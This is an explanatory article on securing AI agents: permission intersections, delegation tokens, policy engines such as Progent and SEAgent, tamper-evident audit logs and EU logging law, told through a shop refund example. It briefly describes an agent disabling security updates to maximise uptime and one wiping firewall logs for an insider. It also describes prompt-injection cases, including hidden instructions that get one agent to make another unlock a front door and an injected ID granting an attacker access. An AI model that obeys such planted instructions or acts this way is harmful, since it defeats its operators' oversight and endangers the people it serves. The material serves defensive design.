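The running total stops a customer from splitting a $300 refund into three requests that would each look acceptable by themselves. The same problem arises when an agent combines several permitted steps into a harmful one. The engine can confirm that the order is recent and the amount is small, but the clerk has to look at the photograph to judge whether the shirt was torn, because no rule in the table tests for that.

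The rules limit what the agent may do in general. For a particular request, its effective permission should be the intersection of three sets:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's scope ∩ task's needs

The "user" for a refund is the clerk who approves it. The clerk may refund up to $100 on any order and change delivery addresses. The agent's scope covers refunds up to $100, order lookups and emails, but not address changes. The task is to refund a $40 shirt on order 1042. The intersection of these three sets of permissions lets the agent read order 1042, refund up to $40 on it and email the customer at the address listed there. The agent can't access order 1043 because the task doesn't need it, and it can't change the delivery address because its own scope excludes that. If a manager with a $500 limit approved the request instead, the agent still could not refund more than $100.

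The choice of user matters because if the customer counted as the user, the intersection would never include a refund. David C's rule on dropping privileges had the same problem. The shop can apply his rule to lookups and let the agent use the clerk's authority only for a refund that the clerk has seen.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a similar scheme, in which a role sets the maximum permissions and a classifier determines which ones the task requires. Noyan adds a list of prohibited combinations, which the intersection can't express because it considers each permission separately. The task's needs are the least certain of the three sets, because someone or something has to infer from a customer's message that the job concerns order 1042, while an engineer can simply look up a clerk's rights.

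### What common frameworks leave unchecked

Most developers build agents with ready-made software, which may not check the values in a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three such packages: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can see, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain's usual path, for example, looks up the tool by name and checks that the inputs have the right form, so an attacker's account number would pass.

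To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to an imitation payments system and supplied a fixed model output that changed the account receiving a merchant's money. LangChain ran the call, but ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It blocked none of the ten legitimate calls in a separate set.

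The perfect scores come from one independent researcher testing his own product on simulated payments, so they deserve less weight than the reading of the code, which anyone can repeat. Agents built with these packages may still be protected, because developers can add a check, Stripe's keys can restrict what the toolkit does, and Stripe's own servers may apply further controls. But a developer who has chosen the agent's tools carefully may wrongly assume that no other safeguard is needed.

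The missing check matters more often with some models than with others. In the same paper, Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models on injections that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. A better model lowers the risk considerably, but a shop handling thousands of routine messages has a strong reason to pick a cheap one.

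A defence that fixes the sequence of tools in advance can still pass a malicious value to one of them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, in which a model plans the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message. The agent followed the plan and gave the attacker access.

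### Who is acting, and for whom

A policy engine can only apply the right rule if it can identify the agent making the request. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and that a central system issue and track these identities. Staff can then find and remove agents that nobody uses any more. IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and that the agent be unable to pass it on.

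OAuth, a widely used standard for connecting one service to another, provides much of what is needed to enforce fixed permission rules. When someone connects an app to a Google account, Google shows a login page, asks for consent and issues the app a temporary access token. The app presents this token with each request and never sees the password. The token carries one or more scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. An attacker who steals a ten-minute token can use it for ten minutes at most, whereas a stolen password may work for months.

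The internet standard RFC 8693 defines an extension called token exchange, which records who is acting for whom. In the shop, the application would send an authorization server one token for the clerk and one for the refund agent. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which names the clerk as the person whose authority is being used and the agent as the current actor. The payment system can then distinguish a refund the clerk made from one the agent made on the clerk's behalf.

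The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange can represent both arrangements, so an auditor who knows only that a company uses token exchange can't tell whether its records will show the agent. The same paper describes a companion feature that ties a token to a particular service, so that a token for the shop's order database wouldn't work at its payment provider.

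The Model Context Protocol's current authorization rules build on OAuth. They recommend that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). A server deciding whether a token is sufficient must "account for scope hierarchies, where a broader scope implies narrower ones". For example, if the refund agent held a scope for managing orders, a server would not ask it for a separate scope to read them.

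A scope usually permits a type of action without limiting values such as the amount, so a token with a "refund" scope would let the shop's agent refund $40 or $4,000. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) calls this a basic mismatch with agents, because a user wants one particular transfer and the scope permits transfers in general. It proposes PAuth, which derives a signed permission, including the specific values, from the wording of the task. PAuth admitted every legitimate task and blocked every attack on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in simulated banking, travel and office work, and in a trial with the personal assistant OpenClaw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that task wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader permission than the user intended. For a job as stable as the shop's, an ordinary token plus a policy engine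 that checks the amount is simpler.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Delegation gets harder when agents start other agents. The refund agent might ask a sub-agent to summarise a long complaint. The sub-agent only needs to read the complaint, but the simplest way to build it is to give it a copy of the refund agent's token, which would also let it issue refunds while it reads a stranger's text.

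CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. When the agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, which must stay within that ceiling. Setting the ceiling first matters because the agent may have read an attacker's instructions by the time it delegates. Comparing a sub-agent's permissions with its parent's requires no judgement, and Shah and Kathrotia list it among the checks that software can make without calling a model. The comparison ensures that the sub-agent has no more authority than its parent, but it can't show that the sub-agent needed all the authority it received.

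Token exchange can also record a chain of delegation, with each earlier actor nested inside the next. Under RFC 8693, however, a service decides on access based only on the person named in the token and the current actor, and the earlier actors are listed just for information. A shop that wanted to refuse refunds requested through any chain that includes an outside company's agent would have to write that rule into its own policy engine.

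An agent can get around these limits by asking another agent for help. Ji and colleagues built a home system in which a third-party search agent had no access to the door lock. Hidden instructions told the search agent to ask the other agents to unlock the front door before each search, and the lock agent unlocked it. The search agent gained no new permissions, because the lock agent used its own authority, as Hardy's compiler did. Comparing the two agents' permissions would have revealed nothing wrong.

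A permitted call may also give an agent something that no rule anticipated, such as a new resource, or even a new principal, with authority of its own. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* says that after approving the call, the system must decide separately whether to admit what comes back. If a coding agent could create cloud servers, for instance, each new server might come with a key that the original policy did not mention.

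### Rules for jobs that keep changing

The shop can write its policy by hand, but nobody can do that for a personal assistant whose tasks might range from booking a flight to editing a contract. Researchers have built systems that derive the rules from existing information. MiniScope uses the scopes that services publish, Progent uses the user's request, and SEAgent uses labels on the tools.

| | MiniScope | Progent | SEAgent |
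|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what sets the limits | A solver proposes scopes and the user approves them | A language model drafts rules, and staff can add fixed ones | People write rules and check the labels |
| What the engine checks | The method that the agent calls | The tool and its values | The path that information has taken |
| If no rule permits or forbids a call | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, rank one scope above another if it opens every method that the other opens and more. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver chooses scopes to minimise

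Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods the scope opens. At least one selected scope must cover every planned call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer, because services often offer several ways to the same method. Google Calendar does so for 24 of its 37 methods, so a scope that the plan needs for one call may already cover another.

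MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes, either once, for the session, or permanently. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that pass its permission check. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan includes a deletion, so MiniScope asks the user to approve full access to the mailbox, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

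Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured how small the permissions were, how much time the system added and how often it interrupted the user, but not how many attacks it stopped. When asked to choose the smallest permissions, proprietary language models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open-source models reached 20–34%. MiniScope's solver identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests required the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user.

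MiniScope does not stop misuse inside a scope. If the user has let the agent send email, an attacker can still change the recipient. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their "least" set of scopes is unique. Two sets might each be sufficient, with neither contained in the other. If one exposed more contacts and the other more files, a count of methods would not show which was safer, and someone would again have to judge the harm.

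*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts the values an agent can pass to tools as well as the tools it can use. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model drafts a first policy from this request alone, permitting only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account. This requires more tools, so the policy must expand, which needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that person, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this email fools the policy-writing model, adding permission to send email is an expansion, so the approver can refuse it.

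A solver, not a language model, checks whether a policy change expands the agent's permissions. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval.

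Their tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to run the agent and write the policies. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the agent's ability to finish its tasks. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. These results are therefore evidence that the model drafted sensible policies, but they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the automatic approver overrode it. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewing took little effort.

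*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, which people find hard to write, and that hostile text might cause the model that updates these policies to loosen them. The current version of Progent sends any such change to the approver, who might still say yes too easily. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller tricking a shopping agent into preferring its product.

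Mellafe Zuvic and Shi and colleagues disagree about whether a model should write policy. He argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. They reply, in effect, that hand-written policies cannot cover the variety of users' requests. The answer depends largely on whether the user can be trusted. Shi and colleagues trust Progent's first policy because they assume an honest user, and MiniScope relies on the user's approval for the same reason. But the refund agent's user is a customer who may want money that the shop doesn't owe. A model that drafted a policy from "my manager-approved refund is $500" might well allow $500. The shop should therefore write its own limits, which Progent supports through fixed policies that no task-specific rule can override.

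SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built, tracks information as it passes between tools, databases and agents. Each tool is labeled by what it acts on, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. If unfiltered outside information has flowed into a moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something, one rule denies that action. A second rule stops an untrusted agent from using a sensitive tool, directly or through other agents. This second rule blocked the search agent's attempt to open the front door, because SEAgent had recorded the path from the search agent to the lock.

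No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of prompt injections. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an agent without defences. These scores don't show that SEAgent is better than Progent, because people checked SEAgent's labels and wrote its rules, while a model drafted most of Progent's rules. The evidence that SEAgent stops agents from misusing other agents is thinner, because Ji and colleagues demonstrated that defence on a single case. A wrong label would also undermine the result, since SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers and would therefore allow calls to a tool mislabelled as harmless.

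SEAgent's rules can also be too broad. If the refund agent read customers' emails through a tool the shop had labelled as external and unfiltered, the rule on outside information would block every refund, and the shop would have to replace "deny" with "ask". Tight rules can stop legitimate work in any of these systems, so the amount of work they stop has to be measured separately from the number of attacks they block.

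### Where the engine has to stand

A policy engine can check only the actions that pass through it. Developers can install one inside the application, beside it as a separate program, or at a central gateway that serves many agents. IMDA suggests the Model Context Protocol could serve as such a gateway, since it already sits between agents and company systems. Progent can also run as a gateway, but Shi and colleagues warn that it then misses calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never leave the application.

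Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to control. A rule about the refund tool is useless if the agent has only a mouse and keyboard, and a rule about clicks at certain positions would stop working when someone moved a button. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the requests a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser must send a request to issue a refund or change a price. The system needs help from the website's developers, who know what each request does. A shop that can choose would do better to give its agent three narrow tools.

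### What companies have asked of NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its security guidance to AI agents. Its best-known catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, predates them. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing a series of "overlays", which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular uses of AI. The proposed uses included single agents and systems of several agents (Collins, 2025, *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*).

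NIST also asked for advice on securing agents, and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often asked NIST to add overlays for agents to its existing guidance instead of starting afresh. Many wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, with limited permissions that an organisation could revoke at machine speed. They broadly agreed that NIST's identity guidelines, SP 800-63, were a sound basis but did not yet cover agents fully.

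Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one fixed layer of control outside the model. Other commenters cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. CrowdStrike's support is unsurprising because it sells security software. The Forum's position carries more weight because it represents companies that develop leading models, which would have reason to say that better training was enough.

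Agreement on the principle does not settle whose design NIST should adopt. Several companies proposed their own identity systems as the foundation, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST chose one, every other firm would have to build around it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, worried that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use it as a benchmark in negligence cases, and insurers and government buyers to include it in their requirements.

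## The case for recording every agent action

Suppose the shop discovers that its policy engine and clerks let through 30 refunds last month that broke its returns policy. It has to find out how this happened. The payment provider's statement lists the amounts but doesn't show whether the customers' messages misled the model, a new version of the model misapplied the policy, or one clerk approved requests without looking at the photographs. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the shop guesses wrong, it may retrain a clerk while a faulty model keeps proposing bad refunds.

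The shop has to trace each refund to a person or a piece of software, find out what led to it, and correct both the cause and the harm. All of this depends on records made at the time. Advocates of recording every action conclude that an agent shouldn't gain autonomy until its organisation can reconstruct what it did.

The best argument for recording every action is that the record can't be created later. A shop can quickly lower a refund limit that is too high or move an action to another tier, but it can't go back and log last month's actions. The log also matters more as the agent gains autonomy. A clerk who approves every refund may remember an odd request, but once the agent acts alone, the log may be the only account of what happened.

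Tiers and fixed rules need records too. Without a record of past refunds and rejections, the shop can't tell whether small refunds are ready for Tier 1, and its policy engine can't enforce the 30-day limit. A complete record can also help with a harm nobody foresaw, because the shop doesn't have to decide beforehand which actions to record.

A log doesn't stop an agent from doing harm, though. If the agent emails a week's orders to a stranger, a good log will help the shop work out which customers to warn, but it won't get the data back. The argument is more convincing for mistakes that the shop can tolerate once and then correct.

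### From a research paper to official guidance

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They started from the ways people already oversee those who act for them. Employers review their staff, shareholders rely on financial audits, and citizens can request government records. For agents, the paper assessed real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that show which agent was involved in an interaction. Investigators would use the logs to trace the source of a harm, and developers could study them to find new kinds of misbehaviour to monitor for.

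In one of the paper's examples, a company tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. Any bias in its choices might show up only across many decisions, perhaps after the company had replaced the agent. The logs would therefore have to outlast the agent, and investigators might have to combine them with its successor's. Sub-agents raise a similar problem. Stopping an agent may mean stopping every sub-agent it started, but Chan and colleagues noted that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created one.

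The paper sets out options and their drawbacks, and suggests collecting more information where the activity is riskier. It doesn't call for immediate adoption or say that logs must come first. Someone must therefore judge the risk before deciding how much to record, though an organisation can make a short entry for every action and add detail for the riskier ones.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) built on this work. It argued that visibility was still limited and should be a priority for developers and regulators. Official guidance has since moved the same way. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components in version 1.5 of its framework. ASD's ACSC and its partners want comprehensive logging on by default, with a unified log of exchanges between agents. In one of their hypothetical cases, several agents jointly approve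 a payment or update a record, and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which part was at fault.

### What each entry needs

A complete record has an entry for every action the agent takes or attempts, but it needn't include a full copy of what the model reads. It should include refused calls because a run of them may be the first sign of an attack. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to prioritise reviewing cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action.

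Suppose a customer's $80 kettle arrives cracked. The customer complains, the agent looks up the order and proposes a full refund, and a clerk named Priya approves it. The shop's record of the refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 5,118, on 9 March at 14:06:31 | The order of events |
| Agent and version | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Whether the trouble began after a change to the agent's instructions or tools |
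| Model version | The exact name of the model that replied | Whether the trouble began with a new model |
| Delegating person | Priya, support clerk | Whose authority the agent used |
| Task | Complaint 871, cracked kettle | What the agent was supposed to be doing |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund: order 2217, $80 | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Policy decision | Ask a clerk, under rule 4 of policy version 12 | Whether the engine applied the right rule |
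| Approval | Priya, at 14:06:12, for $80 on order 2217 | Who agreed, and to what |
| Result | Paid, provider's reference R-5530 | Whether the money moved |
| Previous step | Entry 5,117, order lookup | What led to the request |

The shop has to record the delegating person for each action, not once per conversation, because the lookup used the customer's authority and the refund used Priya's. A delegation token can fill in this field automatically.

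The shop should record the policy's version number because limits change. If it lowers its refund ceiling to $50 in June, an auditor who knew only the new rule would mistake the March refund for a breach. The shop should also record the exact call that Priya saw when she gave her approval, so that anyone can compare it with the call that ran.

The application should write these entries, since it already holds the facts and the model may misstate them. If it logs a payment only after the provider responds, a crash before then can leave a completed payment unrecorded. It is safer to write one entry before sending the call and another when the result arrives. The table above combines the two for ease of reading. It omits the model's reasons because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

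Other parties can see parts of the chain that the shop can't. Chan and colleagues suggest that the organisation running an agent and the company providing a tool could both keep logs. The organisation could use its logs to study how the tool affects the agent, while the provider could study the tool's effects. An auditor can use the provider's reference number to match the shop's log entry to the provider's.

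### How OpenTelemetry represents the chain

Engineers already use a common format for following a request through many programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the data software produces about its own operation. It calls one timed operation, such as a database query, a span, and a connected set of spans a trace. Each span has its own ID, the trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it.

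The project has also drafted conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for the details in each span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover an agent's run as a whole, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include the individual tool calls. The kettle refund would produce a trace roughly like this:

- `invoke_agent` (the refund agent handles the complaint)
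  - `chat` (the model reads the complaint and requests the order)
  - `execute_tool` (the application reads order 2217)
  - `chat` (the model reads the order and requests a refund)
  - `execute_tool` (the application issues the refund)

The lookup and the refund have the same parent, so an investigator would infer from their times that one followed the other. The shop's own "previous step" field makes that link explicit. Other fields fit the conventions unevenly:

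| Field in the shop's record | Standard name | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Conversation about the task | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the developer opts in |
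| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the developer opts in |
| Delegating person, policy decision, approval | No dedicated name among the tool-call fields | Only if the developer adds one |

By default, the trace would show that the agent called the refund tool at 14:06, but not the amount or the order. OpenTelemetry leaves out arguments and results because they may contain sensitive information. The missing names in the last row are a more basic gap. TinyFish, a software company, observes that developers can use the agent fields to see which software ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. The shop can add custom fields for these details, but another company's tools won't be able to interpret them.

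An audit log also needs to be more complete than telemetry. An engineer studying slow responses can keep one trace in a hundred, and OpenTelemetry's conventions allow this. If the shop sampled its audit log at that rate, it would probably have no entry for the refund a customer was disputing.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A search for the old name would miss newer records. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. He reports that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Wang, writing for a company that sells an AI gateway, recommends adopting the conventions but tracking the version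 in use. He adds that developers who use a gateway must separately record any tool that runs inside the application.

Companies aren't waiting for a final version. In October, Anthropic released a public beta that sends traces of Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools developers already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). The beta makes it easier to start a record, but the shop must still choose what to record and protect the record from alteration.

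### Making tampering visible

An agent with enough access can destroy the evidence of its own actions. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives an agent broad access to company devices so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise isolating agents in environments that have no write access to logs.

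The shop can do this by keeping the log in a separate append-only storage service, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be edited or deleted. The application holds a credential for adding entries, and the agent has neither that credential nor a tool that reaches the service. A storage administrator might still be able to change the underlying files, so the shop also needs a way to detect changes.

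A hash chain provides one. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly find other data that produces the same code. Take three entries: the order lookup (r₁), the refund (r₂) and a confirmation email (r₃). The log service calculates

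h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(r₂ + h₁)

h₃ = H(r₃ + h₂)

where H is the hash function and "+" means joining two pieces of data end to end. In a log that had started earlier, h₁ would also include the hash of the entry before it. Because each hash depends on the previous one, h₃ depends on all three entries.

Now suppose an administrator changes the approver in the refund entry from Priya to Tom. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

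| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| r₁, order lookup | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| r₂, refund | 9c07 | e25b |
| r₃, confirmation email | 71d4 | 08ae |

1. If the administrator changes only the name, an auditor who recalculates the hash of r₂ gets e25b. The log still has 9c07, so the auditor knows that something in the entry has changed.
2. If the administrator also replaces 9c07 with e25b, r₂ passes the check. But the hash of r₃ now comes out as 08ae, and the log still has 71d4.
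3. If the administrator replaces that hash too, every entry passes. An auditor who has only the log can't detect the change.

The shop must therefore keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't alter it, such as with an outside auditor. The auditor's copy is 71d4 and the altered log ends in 08ae, so the mismatch exposes the change. Without the outside copy, the administrator could also simply delete the email entry undetected, because the other two entries would still form a valid chain.

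The less often the shop sends out the hash, the more entries someone could rewrite unnoticed. If it does so hourly, an administrator could still alter any entries made since the last copy. The chain can't restore the original entries, so the shop also needs a backup of the log. The checks also won't detect an entry that was false when the application wrote it.

### Retention, privacy and secrets

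A complete log can undo much of the protection gained by narrowing an agent's permissions. The refund agent can see only one customer's order at a time, but a log that copies every order it reads becomes a second customer database, which engineers can open whenever they investigate a fault. Logs can also contain personal data as defined by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance.

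They recommend giving each reader only the records and detail needed for a legitimate purpose. A manager who wants to know how often clerks reject refunds needs only a monthly total. An engineer comparing two models can work with entries that don't identify customers. An investigator looking into the cracked kettle needs to identify only the customer involved, and could be required to give a reason first.

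The shop should also keep passwords and access tokens out of the log. If an application logs the full request it sends to the payment provider, it may also log the secret key, and anyone who can read the log could then issue refunds. The application can record an identifier for the key instead. It can't count on removing a secret later, because append-only storage is designed to prevent removal. Customers may also paste card numbers or passwords into their complaints, so the application needs to filter that text before storing it, though filters don't catch everything.

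Deletion is awkward for the same reason. If a customer has a right to have a complaint erased, deleting the text from a hash chain would look like tampering. One solution is to store the complaint separately and put only a reference and a hash of its text in the log. The shop can then delete the complaint without breaking the chain. A short text, such as a phone number, needs a random value mixed in before hashing, because otherwise someone could try every possible number until the hash matched. The shop deletes the random value along with the text.

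Different fields need different retention periods. Records may be needed years later if a harm emerges slowly, as with the hiring agent, but deleting them quickly protects privacy. The shop might keep amounts, approvals and policy decisions for several years and customers' messages for a few months. When it deletes its oldest entries, it should keep the last deleted entry's hash so that auditors can still check the rest.

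An organisation can't always rely on its model provider's logs, because some providers offer business customers a service that stores no inputs or outputs, or deletes them after a short time. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. Providers can still monitor for abuse as it happens, because a filter can block a message without storing it. Not keeping logs protects confidential material, but it means the organisation has to keep its own record if it wants to investigate anything later.

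### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, such systems must technically allow for "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use them, to keep logs for at least six months.

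Article 12 mostly sets purposes for logs instead of listing fields to record. As Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces it, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* translates these purposes into engineering tasks, such as finding the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and detecting gradual changes in the data.

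The Act does specify log fields for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* lists them as the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's draft mistakenly presents much the same list as a minimum for every high-risk system.

It is debatable how much of Article 12 an ordinary log would satisfy. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight, which those entries miss. On that view, the shop would need the "delegating person" and "approval" rows in its table to comply with the law.

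The refund agent probably falls outside these duties. The high-risk category includes stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagined would probably qualify.

The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under Annex I. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay was meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began.

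Ben, writing for the software vendor Grepture, advises companies not to use the extra time to put off logging. He argues that they can produce missing paperwork on demand, but evidence takes time to accumulate. Vendors have an interest in giving this advice, but it is sound for anyone planning to widen an agent's autonomy before the deadline. A company that waits until December 2027 to switch on its logs may meet the legal requirement and still have no record of how its agent behaved in 2026.

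## Can the risk of an action be judged in advance?

Risk tiers and fixed rules both depend on people being able to judge how harmful an action will be before an agent takes it. They often can, since anyone can see that deleting the order database would be worse than reading one order. Their judgment is less reliable when harm comes from several actions together, or when an agent's credentials permit more than anyone realised.

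ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that fixed permission checks often miss the context of a decision, and that agents may chain tools together in unexpected ways, turning small errors into serious ones. In one of their examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible turns off its security updates because installing them requires a restart. Someone rating "change an update setting" by itself could reasonably have called it routine maintenance.

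### Harm from permitted actions

Suppose the shop's policy engine limits each refund to $100 and checks nothing else about the amount. A customer buys five $90 jackets and asks for a refund on each in a separate message. All five pass and the agent pays out $450, although a single $450 request would have gone to a manager. Clerks may not notice the pattern, especially if the requests reach different people.

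The shop's own policy limits each customer to a total of $100 in refunds over 30 days, so the engine would refuse to refund the second jacket. But someone who opened 20 accounts could still claim $90 through each, or $1,800 in total. The shop could also limit the agent's total refunds to $1,000 a day, which would stop the fraud after 11 refunds that day. But if a batch of $80 kettles arrived cracked, the agent could refund only 12 of them in a day, and the thirteenth honest customer would have to wait.

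The engine also has to add each refund to the total before paying it. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the old total and approve both. Cumulative limits work only for things that add up, such as money, records read or emails sent. They are little help when a single disclosure causes most of the harm.

Reading an order and sending an email can cause such a disclosure, even though the shop permits both. The shop prevents the most obvious case by letting the agent write only to the email address on an order, but a disclosure can still happen if the agent keeps a memory between conversations. Suppose a customer, Amina, verifies her identity and asks about a parcel, so the agent reads her order, which includes her home address. An hour later, another customer, Carl, asks where his parcel went. The agent mixes up the two orders and tells him that it went to Amina's address.

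The engine was right to allow the lookup, because Amina had verified her identity, and right to pass the email to a clerk, because it was going to the email address on Carl's order. The clerk sees an ordinary reply about a delivery and will probably approve it, unless they compare the street address in the email with the one on Carl's order.

Tracking the flow of data could catch this leak. The system labels each piece of data with a list of the people who may receive it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces may go only to people who are on every piece's list. Amina's order may go to Amina and the staff, and Carl's to Carl and the staff. Text based on both orders may therefore go only to the staff, so the engine would block the email to Carl. Denning set out the theory behind such labels in 1976, as Parisel notes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026).

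A language model draws on all the text in front of it, and the tracking system can't reliably tell which parts influenced a reply. A cautious system therefore treats every reply as based on everything the agent has read. Under this rule, once the agent had read both orders, it could not email either customer, even to say that a parcel would arrive on Tuesday. The shop can avoid this by clearing the agent's memory between customers, but the agent then loses earlier conversations that might have been useful. Tracking also ends when data leaves the system, for example if a clerk copies an address from the agent's draft into another email. It would not catch the jacket refunds either, because the customer gains money and no secret information moves.

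A third option is to write rules about sequences of actions. Parisel cites 1999 work by Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri that formalised rules about who performs each task in a business workflow and in what order. The shop could require an identity check and an order lookup before any refund. It could also prevent a clerk who has changed an order's delivery address from approving a refund on that order.

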